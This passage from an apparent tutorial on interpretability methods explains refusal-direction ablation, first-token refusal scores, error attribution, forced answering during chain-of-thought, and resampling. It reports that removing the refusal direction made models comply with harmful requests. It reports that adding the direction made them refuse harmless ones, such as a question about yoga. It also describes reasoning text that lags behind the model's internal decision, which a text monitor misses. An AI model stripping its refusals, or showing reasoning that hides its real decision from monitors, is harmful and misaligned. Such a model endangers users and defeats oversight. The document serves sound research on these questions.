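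### Checking the score against full replies

For Gemma 2B, the score separated harmful from harmless instructions, but this shows only that it tracks the kind of request. Full replies of up to 512 tokens give stronger evidence. In 13 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions, and added it while they responded to 100 harmless ones. Removing it reduced refusals and led to unsafe replies, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

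In one example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A direction that only promoted the word "I" could also have produced "I would be happy to help", so the effect went beyond the first token.

The researchers assessed the replies in two ways. The first counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is not fully independent of the first-token score, because many of these phrases begin with the tokens that score measures. The second used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the reply was harmful, so it provides better evidence that the tested model had complied. The results don't establish what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues note that it could stand for something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

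### When the opening misleads

The list of openings has to suit the model and the kind of refusal, as later work shows. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions it can't answer, which differs from refusing a harmful request. The ten tokens that the internal direction promoted most were all forms of "as", followed by "there". A score based on "I" would miss such refusals. The paper calls an opening "a propensity, not a guarantee" and reports a judge's verdict on the reply alongside the first-token rate.

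Even a token trained to mark a decision may not match the rest of the output. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models trained to begin each reply with one special token if they refuse and another if they answer. The refusal token made a refusal very likely but did not guarantee one, so the researchers still used a language model to judge the replies. The tool-call marker is more reliable because it is part of the call itself, while a refusal token only labels the reply that should follow.

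Compliance is also harder to recognise from the first word than refusal. In a demonstration from *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, the most likely first token after harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26. Arditi and colleagues avoided listing every helpful opening by comparing the probability of refusal tokens with that of all other tokens.

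*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) instead compares eight refusal words, including "I" and "sorry", with eight compliance words, including "Sure" and "Here". This ignores irrelevant openings, but it can favour one group even when both are unlikely, so answer-set mass matters here too. To test whether a component specifically favours refusal, the paper repeats the measurement with 16 control vocabularies of the same size. Half contain random tokens, and half contain tokens whose rows in $W_U$ have about the same norms as those of the original words. Without these controls, a component with large outputs could seem to promote refusal just because it affects many tokens.

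*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models are less likely to refuse when they must answer with a letter, so the score can't be carried over to a multiple-choice prompt.

### Where a wrong answer begins

Most outputs have neither a marker nor a stock opening, but if one contains an error, a researcher can look for the token where it first went wrong. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* for failures on four benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. One task asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The researchers compared the comma's logit with that of " and", which would have followed the instruction.

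They chose the two tokens as follows:

1. Four language models each proposed the first token at which the output left a correct path. Human annotators checked the cases in which at least two of the models agreed.
2. The researchers looked through the ten most likely alternatives at that position for one that would put the output back on a correct path. If they found none, they consulted a larger model from the same family.
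3. They kept the pair only if the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher, which makes it at least 2.7 times as likely as the right one. Rounding in the calculations can shift a logit difference by about 0.5, so smaller gaps would be unreliable.

Finding the first wrong token is partly a matter of judgment. On the three benchmarks for which Tan and colleagues report agreement, at least two of the four models proposed tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89% of cases, but at least two chose the same token in only 56% to 74%. A gap of three positions can matter a lot, because the model that wrote the output may have been choosing between quite different words at each position.

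To explain the wrong choice, the researchers traced the logit difference back to every token in the input. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, gives each state a share of the difference, and works roughly like multiplying the state by the gradient. For the state $h_i$ at position $i$, with components $h_{i,k}$, the share is

$$R_i \approx \sum_k h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial\,(z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{right}})}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

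The method uses special rules for the gradient in the network's non-linear steps. Unlike attribution patching, it needs no corrupted prompt. This helps with an agent's prompt of 12,000 tokens, where a matching prompt with one controlled change would be hard to write.

A share is positive if it favours the wrong token and negative if it favours the right one. In the itinerary, the instruction's word "commas" should have had a negative share because it counts against writing a comma. Its share was not negative in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it was clearly negative in the 4-billion-parameter model.

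### Which failures the method can explain

| Benchmark | Task | Average input (tokens) | Failures with a usable pair (%) | Result of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 12,374 | 17.0 | Input shares informative in most cases |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 169 | 19.6 | Input shares informative in most cases |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 20.8 | Input shares informative in most cases |
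| MATH | Mathematics problems | 116 | 40.7 | Many cases unexplained |

Where the method was informative, the model had most often given too little weight to a relevant part of the input, as with "commas". When the input shares gave no clue, the researchers built a graph that traced the difference through the layers. The graph helped in one case where the model should have written an opening bracket but wrote "First". The evidence for the bracket became stronger than the evidence for "First" at layer 16, but large contributions in later layers put "First" ahead again.

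Arithmetic errors were harder to explain. In one MATH problem, the model had to calculate $1.0175^{20}$, which is about 1.415. It wrote "1.4" and then chose "0" over "1". Knowing which input tokens affected that digit doesn't explain how the model calculated it. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons instead of whole states.

The last column covers only the failures with a usable pair. The researchers excluded about two thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because no replacement token met their standard. In some of those cases, the model may have been unable to finish the task from any starting point, and in others it may have gone wrong gradually. The method therefore works best on errors that a single token could have prevented, and the results provide little evidence about other errors.

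Annotators can also disagree about which patterns are informative. Two annotators judged how well the attribution explained each failure. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. Afterward, they agreed on 88% of a set of 34 EvalPlus cases.

A masking test gives firmer support. In 60 failures, hiding an average of 1.7 of the highest-ranked input tokens stopped the wrong token from being the model's first choice. A simple gradient method needed 3.7 and sometimes failed. The test shows that the highlighted tokens affect the error, but not that hiding them leads to a correct answer. It also has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how easily hiding random tokens would have removed the errors.

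### Credit for the model's own words

After a model starts its reply, its input at each step includes what it has already written. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, illustrates the problem this causes with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", so an attribution method may attribute "noir" mostly to them. But the French sentence ends in "noir" because the English one contains "black". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating a high attribution score for the model's own words as evidence that the prompt didn't matter.

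Nguyen used integrated gradients to measure how much a model's output can be attributed to the text it has already generated. This method averages the gradient along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. The test used OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10% and the chat template tokens 36%.

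A researcher who wants to know about the prompt can keep the generated words in the run but exclude them from the attribution. When Nguyen did this, it also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original, and on average only 56% of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same.

Holding "Le chien est" fixed leaves out part of the prompt's influence. The English sentence affects "noir" directly, but it also affects "Le chien est", which then helps produce "noir", and this second route is lost. To cover more of the prompt's influence, a researcher can add up the log probabilities of all the output tokens and attribute the sum to the prompt. This attribution includes the prompt's direct effect on every word of the translation, but it no longer isolates one decision, because the choice of "Le" counts as well as the choice of "noir".

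Nguyen's percentages come from short answers, mainly one model and a single attribution method, so they may not apply to a long report or an agent's work. Generated text could take a larger share of the attribution there simply because there is more of it. Tan and colleagues make this easier to spot by reporting separate totals for the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far. The problem does not arise at the first token of a reply to a single-turn prompt, because the model has not written anything yet, but the context in the multi-turn tool-call tests included the model's own earlier turns.

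### Choices that precede their token

A model can make a decision before it writes the token that shows it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, so the model did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

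The researchers tested whether these features affected the next line by changing them at the line break. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", which made sense but did not rhyme. In both cases, the words before the ending changed to suit it. This is good evidence that the model chose a likely ending in advance and wrote towards it, at least in this example.

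*What's the plan?* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. It used steering vectors made from average differences between states, a much simpler method than attribution graphs. Steering changed the planned endings across the models, so this kind of planning is not unique to Claude.

In these questions, planning affects the choice of read-out position. If the answer is "elephant", the model has to write "an" first, which already rules out answers such as "whale". The paper also reports representations of the planned answer at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The end of the question is therefore a better place to start patching than the position just before "elephant".

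## Forcing a short answer partway through reasoning

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens between a question and its answer. Patching at the end of the question can find a choice the model made before it began to write, but not one that depends on results it works out while writing. To track such a choice, a researcher can stop the model at successive points in its reasoning and make it answer immediately. This method, called forced answering, goes back to Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who used it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to test whether models rely on the reasoning they write.

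### From reasoning to an answer trajectory

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, apply the method in four steps:

1. The model answers a question normally. The researcher saves its reasoning and splits it into $n$ sentences.
2. The researcher gives the model the question and only the first $i$ sentences, followed by the marker that normally ends its reasoning.
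3. The researcher adds an answer prefix, such as `{"answer": "` for a multiple-choice question, so that the next token has to be the answer.
4. The researcher records the answer, $A_i$, and repeats steps 2 and 3 for every $i$ from 0 to $n$.

The answer prefix is a prefill, like those used in multiple-choice tests, so each interruption is a single-token format with its own logits. For mathematics problems, the prefix opens the box where the model must write its result, and the study includes only problems whose right answer is one token. For tool choices, the prefix is the start of a tool call, up to the tool's name. Search queries don't fit in one token, so the researchers let the model write the whole query and used a separate text encoder to measure whether two queries meant nearly the same thing.

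The answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$ form an answer trajectory, which starts with the answer the model gives without any reasoning. The last switch comes right after step

$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

and the final answer holds from step $t^*+1$ onwards. If the answer never changes, $t^*$ is −1. That step is one possible commitment point, meaning the step from which a researcher treats the answer as settled.

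Suppose a model must choose the capital of Australia from (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth. The reasoning and numbers in the table are illustrative. Confidence is the probability of the most likely answer token.

| Step | Sentence just written | Tokens so far | Forced answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 | A | 0.40 |
| 1 | Sydney is the largest city in Australia. | 8 | A | 0.45 |
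| 2 | But the country built a new capital between Sydney and Melbourne. | 20 | B | 0.85 |
| 3 | That city is Canberra. | 26 | B | 0.88 |
| 4 | Wait, parliament used to meet in Melbourne. | 35 | C | 0.75 |
| 5 | It moved to Canberra in 1927. | 43 | B | 0.90 |
| 6 | So Melbourne is no longer the capital. | 51 | B | 0.95 |
| 7 | The answer is B. | 57 | B | 0.99 |

The last switch comes after step 4, so the final answer holds from step 5, and 14 of the 57 tokens (25%) come after that. The brief switch to Melbourne makes this point so late. To ignore such brief changes, Datta and colleagues also smooth the trajectory by accepting a new answer only when it has held for $k$ steps in a row. With $k=2$, the smoothed trajectory moves to B at step 3 and stays there, which leaves 31 tokens (54%).

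Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look instead for the largest one-step rise in confidence $p_i$:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Here that is step 2, where confidence rises by 0.40, and 37 tokens (65%) come after it. The commitment point in the same reasoning is therefore step 2, 3 or 5, depending on the definition.

### How often the answer changes

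Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The table shows the results for the smallest, Qwen3-4B, before smoothing.

| Task | Answer never changed (%) | Average number of changes | Tokens after the last change | Share of reasoning tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7 | 0.21 | 647 | 41.3 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 3.59 | 555 | 35.7 |
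| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 0.85 | 148 | 64.7 |
| Mathematics | 19.4 | 7.15 | 847 | 42.6 |

As its main results for this model, the paper reports that answers changed on only 32% of queries and that an average of 760 tokens followed the last change. These figures appear to come from the smoothed trajectories. Without smoothing, answers changed on about 37% of queries when tasks are weighted by their number of questions. The token averages must also leave out traces in which the answer never changed, because every token in those traces would count. For tool choice, that leaves about 23 of 1,000 traces.

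The effect of reasoning varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Qwen3-4B nearly always chose the same tool with and without reasoning, but it changed its answer on four out of five mathematics problems. Skipping the reasoning altogether lowered its accuracy by 14.6 percentage points on multiple choice and by 60.3 points on mathematics. The paper's title fits the tool-choice results well but the mathematics results poorly.

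Even on mathematics, though, much of the reasoning came after the answer had last changed. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal states to detect when the current answer was already the final one, then stopped the model there. One setting cut 836 tokens per mathematics problem and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

A stable answer can still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the answer never changed in 39.2% of cases, but accuracy was only 5.2%. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, only 16.4% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change in the answer.

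### Forced answers, probes and a text monitor

If a forced answer is already stable, a person reading the reasoning may or may not be able to tell. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this with two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning:

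- Forced answering, with the probabilities of the letters A to D as the prediction.
- An attention probe, which reads the internal states at all the tokens so far and learns which of them to weight most.
- A text monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which read the reasoning so far and named the answer the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A".

The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and probes predicted the final answer well from the start, but the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

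The researchers measured the difference in how quickly the methods' accuracy rose. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

| Model | Questions | Forced answer and monitor | Probe and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.334 | 0.435 |
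| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.185 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easier questions performative, because it reads like an attempt to work out an answer that the model's internal states already indicate. The comparison is somewhat biased toward this reading, because the monitor had to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned one way, while a forced answer always names a letter, even if it is a guess. But the same instructions applied to GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no gap, so they can't explain the difference between the two sets of questions.

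Agreement between forced answers and probes is also useful evidence because the two methods have different weaknesses. A probe might learn to solve the questions itself, while a forced answer depends on an artificial interruption. Probes trained on random labels scored 28%, about chance, while the real probes scored 88%. This is good evidence that the real probes read information already present in the model.

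### One large jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and added "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by the start of a box.

Many of these answers take several tokens, but the researchers measured confidence from the first token alone. In one trace, Qwen3-14B's final answer was 49, but at earlier points it would have answered 420 or 406. All three begin with the token "4", so a high probability for "4" did not show which number the model preferred. The researchers discarded traces with such collisions, which made up about 9% of all traces but 57% of Gemma's traces on the 2025 AIME.

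They also discarded traces in which the model was right without any reasoning, so their results concern problems on which reasoning helped. The figures for Qwen3-4B, however, include questions that the model could answer without reasoning.

In the remaining traces, confidence usually rose in one jump. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma, depending on the test, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. In some traces, the model held other answers with high confidence before the jump and later dropped them. These traces were 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer.

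The researchers used a probe to find the jump while the model was still writing. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by a median of up to 55%, depending on the model and test. Two cases reached 55%. In one of them, Gemma on MATH-500 (a set of competition problems), the probe fired too early on 16% of traces and never fired on another 25%. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a cautious setting kept 98% of the full accuracy and used 26% fewer tokens. The tradeoff was worse on the logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and token use fell by only 6%.

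### Adding up the wordings of an answer

A single answer prefix measures only one way of giving the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, instead list several wordings for each answer and add up their probabilities. If $W(a)$ is the set of wordings for answer $a$, and $x$ is the text so far, the score for a yes/no question is

$$\delta = \log\frac{\sum_{y\in W(\text{yes})} P(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y\in W(\text{no})} P(y\mid x)}$$

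A wording can be any number of tokens long. Suppose two wordings of "yes" have probabilities of 0.030 and 0.010, and two wordings of "no" have 0.004 and 0.001. The totals are 0.040 and 0.005, so $\delta = \log(0.040/0.005) = \log 8 \approx 2.08$. If each answer had only one wording, and that wording were a single token, $\delta$ would be the ordinary logit difference.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. It added the numbers in stages, wrote "even" or "odd" on the fourth line, and ended with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". The researchers computed $\delta$ at every token before the verdict. They defined the commitment point as the first token at which $\delta$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, provided the preference never flips afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the verdict.

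They then repeated the experiment with templates that controlled the output format more tightly. The last column of the table shows how often a simple rule, applied during generation, picked the eventual answer in the original templates. The rule stopped as soon as $|\delta|$ reached 2 and $\delta$ had kept the same sign over the last three tokens.

| Task | Lead, original templates (tokens) | Lead, stricter templates (tokens) | Live rule correct (%) |
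|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52.1 |
| Same, with a reworded template | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52.1 |
| Same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51.0 |
| Which of two sums is larger | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95.3 |

A lead of three or four tokens is small. If the stricter templates kept the line containing "even" or "odd", the model's preference may have stabilized only after it had written the answer in another form.

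The last column shows a more general problem, which is that a researcher can identify the commitment point only in hindsight, after learning which preference lasted. On the even-or-odd tasks, the live rule did no better than chance because the model often had a strong preference that it later reversed. Rules tuned on other examples from the stricter templates were correct 89.5% to 100% of the time.

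The answer wording also affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues scored the bare answer words instead of a full final line, the preferred answer stayed the same in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. In the middle of the template, the model is unlikely to write a verdict next, so the answer-set mass may be tiny and $\delta$ may mean little.

### Copying an answer from the reasoning

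In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested models while they were generating their reasoning and reports that fewer than 5% of answers were settled early.

The paper's main experiments gave models a finished chain of reasoning for a GSM8K mathematics problem and asked for the answer. The chains usually ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Earlier studies had corrupted parts of such chains and treated the parts whose corruption lowered accuracy most as the important reasoning. When Garcia corrupted the last third of each chain, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed just the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so the model had mostly been reading the answer from that line.

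In another test, correct reasoning ended with a line giving the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in models with seven billion parameters, and models with three to seven billion gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so in 1%.

This is a problem for forced answering, because the interrupted model also reads reasoning before answering. In the Canberra example, the reasoning names Canberra at step 3, so a later forced answer of B could come from a judgment that persists in the model's internal states or from copying the most recent conclusion. The trajectory looks the same in both cases, but a researcher could tell them apart by changing the stated conclusion, for example to Perth, and checking whether the forced answer changes too.

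Copying could also explain part of the results of a test that Scalena and colleagues ran on gpt-oss-20b. They changed 20% of the numbers in the reasoning by up to 5, either before or after the jump in confidence. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs with changes before the jump and in 95% of runs with changes after it. But when they changed numbers before the jump, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later, intact copy of the result. When they changed numbers after the jump, the earlier part was intact and may already have contained the answer. The comparison shows that the earlier part matters more for reading off the answer, but it doesn't show that the model had stopped computing.

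### Why the estimates differ

Task difficulty is the best-supported explanation for the different estimates. DeepSeek-R1's forced answers were accurate from the start on MMLU-Redux but near chance on GPQA-Diamond. Both benchmarks used four-option questions, so neither the model nor the answer format can explain the difference. MMLU questions mostly require recall, whereas a GSM8K problem takes several calculations, and a model that hasn't done them yet has little to base an answer on. Qwen3-4B's frequent changes on mathematics problems also fit this explanation.

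The results also depend on the model. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, probes predicted the final answer less accurately at the start of the reasoning, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model their accuracy started near chance. A large model may recall an answer that a small one has to work out. Size doesn't explain all the differences, since Gemma settled on its answers much earlier than gpt-oss-20b on the same tests, and the two are close in total size.

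Answer format probably contributes, but these studies don't isolate its effect. A random guess among four letters matches the final answer a quarter of the time, while a random guess at a number almost never does. The tasks on which Qwen3-4B rarely changed its answer also offered a fixed list of options, so its results don't distinguish the effect of format from that of difficulty. Testing the same mathematics problems with and without options would separate the two.

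Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of "early". A model that settles on an answer halfway through 2,000 tokens of reasoning has not decided early, but stopping it there would still save 1,000 tokens. The low rate of early commitment on GSM8K and the large savings from stopping could therefore both be right.

### What a forced answer leaves open

A forced answer shows which answer the model would give if stopped at that point, but not whether the model is undecided. A model that assigns A only slightly more probability than the other options may output A at every interruption, and a researcher who looks only at the letters would see a firm decision. It helps to record the probabilities and to check answer-set mass, the total probability on the allowed answers.

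The model may also give a different answer if it is allowed to finish reasoning. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probes did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the interruption makes the model give a plausible answer based on whatever it is computing at the time. In a forecasting study from July 2026, forced and unforced answers agreed on 67% of questions. Some of the disagreement may be random, since two unforced answers to the same question can also differ.

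High confidence doesn't rule out a later change either. One MMLU question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. A probe on DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% confidence in the answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A program that stopped the model at 90% confidence to save tokens would have recorded the wrong decision.

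The steps after a commitment point may still have an effect. When Scalena and colleagues changed half of the numbers that came after the jump in confidence, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model does use that text. A later step can also be useful without changing the answer. Adding up a bill a second time usually gives the same total, but it would catch a mistake in the first sum. Cutting off the reasoning before a check that found no mistake can't show how useful the check is.

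Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added phrase pushes the model towards an answer it might otherwise have reconsidered, and that the later text may serve purposes their test doesn't measure. A researcher can check whether an unforced run had settled on an answer by letting the model continue from the same point many times and counting how often it reaches each answer.

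## Scoring and resampling whole outputs

Some outputs can't be reduced to a short answer. A threat in an email may result from several paragraphs of reasoning, and a made-up fact may take a whole sentence. To study these outputs, researchers either score complete replies or sample many replies and count the outcomes.

### The probability of a fixed reply

The simplest score for a longer answer is its log probability. The researcher chooses a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens, appends it to the prompt $x$, and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens:

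$$S(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

One forward pass over the fixed text is enough to compute $S(y)$. Dividing $S(y)$ by $n$ gives the mean, which Lee and colleagues used for their cloze scores. The sum and the mean can rank answers differently. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Papua New Guinea is" with either Port Moresby, which is correct, or Lae, which is another large city. Suppose Lae is one token and Port Moresby is three (" Port", " Mores" and "by"). The probabilities are illustrative.

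| Reply | Token probabilities | Product | Sum of logs | Mean of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Lae" | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| " Port Moresby" | 0.30, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.28 | −1.27 | −0.42 |

Lae has the higher sum, but Port Moresby has the higher mean. The choice between the cities happens at the first token, where Lae leads. After " Port", the other two tokens are almost certain whether or not the city is the capital, yet they are two of the three tokens averaged. The right answer has the higher mean here only because its name is long and predictable.

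The sum has the opposite bias, because adding a token can never raise it. If every token has a probability of 0.7, a three-token reply has a probability of 0.34 and a thirty-token reply about 0.00002. Each figure is correct for that exact wording, but a longer answer can usually be worded in more ways, and the score doesn't count the other wordings.

The sum and the mean of the token log probabilities can both hide the effect of a patch. If a patch lowers the probability of the one decisive token in a thirty-token reply from 0.9 to 0.1, the sum falls by 2.2 and the mean by only 0.07. A patch that merely disturbs the style, lowering the log probability of each of the other 29 tokens by 0.1, reduces the sum by 2.9, so it would look more important than the patch that changed the answer. Subtracting the scores of two replies that are identical up to one word removes part of this problem, because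 the shared opening cancels.

### Next-token and joint-token patching

Instead of scoring one reply, a researcher can compare all the model's predictions before and after a patch. Sun's two ways of scoring several tokens do this with the KL divergence. Let $P$ be the original model's distribution, $P'$ the patched model's, and $t_1^*,\dots,t_n^*$ the expected answer to prompt $x$. Next-token patching adds up the divergence at each position, with the expected tokens as the text so far:

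$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_i \mid x, t_1^*,\dots,t_{i-1}^*)\,\big\|\,P'(t_i \mid x, t_1^*,\dots,t_{i-1}^*)\big)$$

Joint-token patching compares the distributions over whole strings. For two tokens, this equals

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_1\mid x)\,\big\|\,P'(t_1\mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{t_1\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_2\mid x,t_1)\,\big\|\,P'(t_2\mid x,t_1)\big)\Big]$$

The difference is in the second term, which averages over the first tokens the original model might write. Suppose the model begins with the expected token 60% of the time and with one other token 40%, and a patch changes only what follows the other token, where the divergence is 2. Next-token patching gives 0 because it leaves out that continuation, while joint-token patching gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

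A researcher can use next-token patching to find which components matter at each step of a known answer, and joint-token patching to also detect effects on answers they did not expect. In practice, they have to approximate the average because there are too many possible beginnings to average over.

Sun used next-token patching to study how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. The model has more than 79,000 connections, and Sun estimated their effects with a form of attribution patching that averages gradients over five steps. The resulting circuits fell into roughly five families. The model used different circuits when the first number was longer than when the second was, and swapping the two lengths changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. A model that treated addition as independent of order should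 show neither difference.

For open-ended text with no expected answer, Sun uses the model's own sampled reply as the target. The comparison run keeps the same prompt but replaces the reply with padding tokens. Copying states from that run into the normal one shows which connections the model needs to reproduce its reply. The result covers only one of the many replies the model could have written.

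### Patching a run and letting it finish

None of these scores measures what the model would write after a patch. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) let the model finish its text and then checked the result. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. On 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two contained a hallucination. For example, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes led to Naypyidaw, which is correct, and sometimes to Yangon, the former capital.

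Two runs of the same prompt have identical internal states until the model samples its first token, so this design needs no corrupted prompt. Akarlar copied one layer's residual stream at the newest token from one run into another and let the model continue. A program classified each output as correct, hallucinated or neither by searching for listed phrases. The table gives the best layer for each of the two main conditions, for patches made at the first step after the prompt.

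| State copied from | Copied into | Outcome counted | Rate (%) | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run, same prompt | Hallucinated run | Correct answer | 33.3 | 24 |
| Hallucinated run, same prompt | Correct run | Hallucination | 87.5 | 24 |
| Correct run, different prompt | Hallucinated run | Correct answer | 12.5 | 48 |
| Another hallucinated run, same prompt | Hallucinated run | Correct answer | 12.5 | 24 |
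| No patch | New run | Correct answer | 10.4 | 48 |

On average across all 28 layers, patching corrupted 68.5% of correct runs and corrected 16.0% of hallucinated ones. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a stable state that is easy to enter but hard to leave.

The controls give some support to the correction effect. The rate of 33.3% is reliably above the unpatched rate (p = 0.025) but not quite reliably above the rate for a different prompt (p = 0.056). Neither test accounts for the fact that the layer was chosen as the best of 28.

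There is no control for corruption, which is a serious gap. In the original samples from the 27 prompts, 55% of completions were hallucinated and 32% were correct, so a patch that only made the model start its answer over would corrupt more runs than it corrected. Copying a state from one correct run into another would show how much of the asymmetry comes from restarting the answer.

The rates are also noisy. Akarlar measured the correction rate at layer 20 and the first step in three sweeps and got 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%. The corruption rate there was 87.5% in one sweep and 58.3% in another. Akarlar argues that correction needs a sustained intervention, because patching four steps instead of one raised the correction rate at layer 20 from 12.5% to 33.3%. But the corruption rate rose by nearly as much, from 58.3% to 75.0%. The experiment used one small model and 24 trials per condition, so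 it is more useful as a design than as evidence about hallucination in general.

### Resampling from each sentence

In a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens, a researcher may not know where to patch. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, look for the sentences that most affect the final answer, without touching the model's internal states. To estimate the effect of sentence $S_i$, they proceed as follows:

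1. They keep the reasoning before $S_i$ and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence, $T_i$.
2. They do the same with $S_i$ in place, which gives another 100 answers. These also serve as the first set for the next sentence, so a trace needs about 100 continuations per sentence.
3. They discard continuations from the first set in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. A separate model turns the sentences into vectors, and a similarity of 0.8 is the cutoff.
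4. They compare the two distributions of final answers, $A'$ without the sentence and $A$ with it:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\big)$$

The main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. One problem was to find the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four bits. The model at first worked toward 20, which comes from counting four bits for all five digits. The share of continuations that reached the right answer declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began to convert the number to decimal.

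The original trace alone could not have shown this, because it ends with the right answer, so even the sentences that made success less likely are followed by a success. Forced answers also did not reveal the effect of sentence 13, because the model had decided on a calculation but not yet done it.

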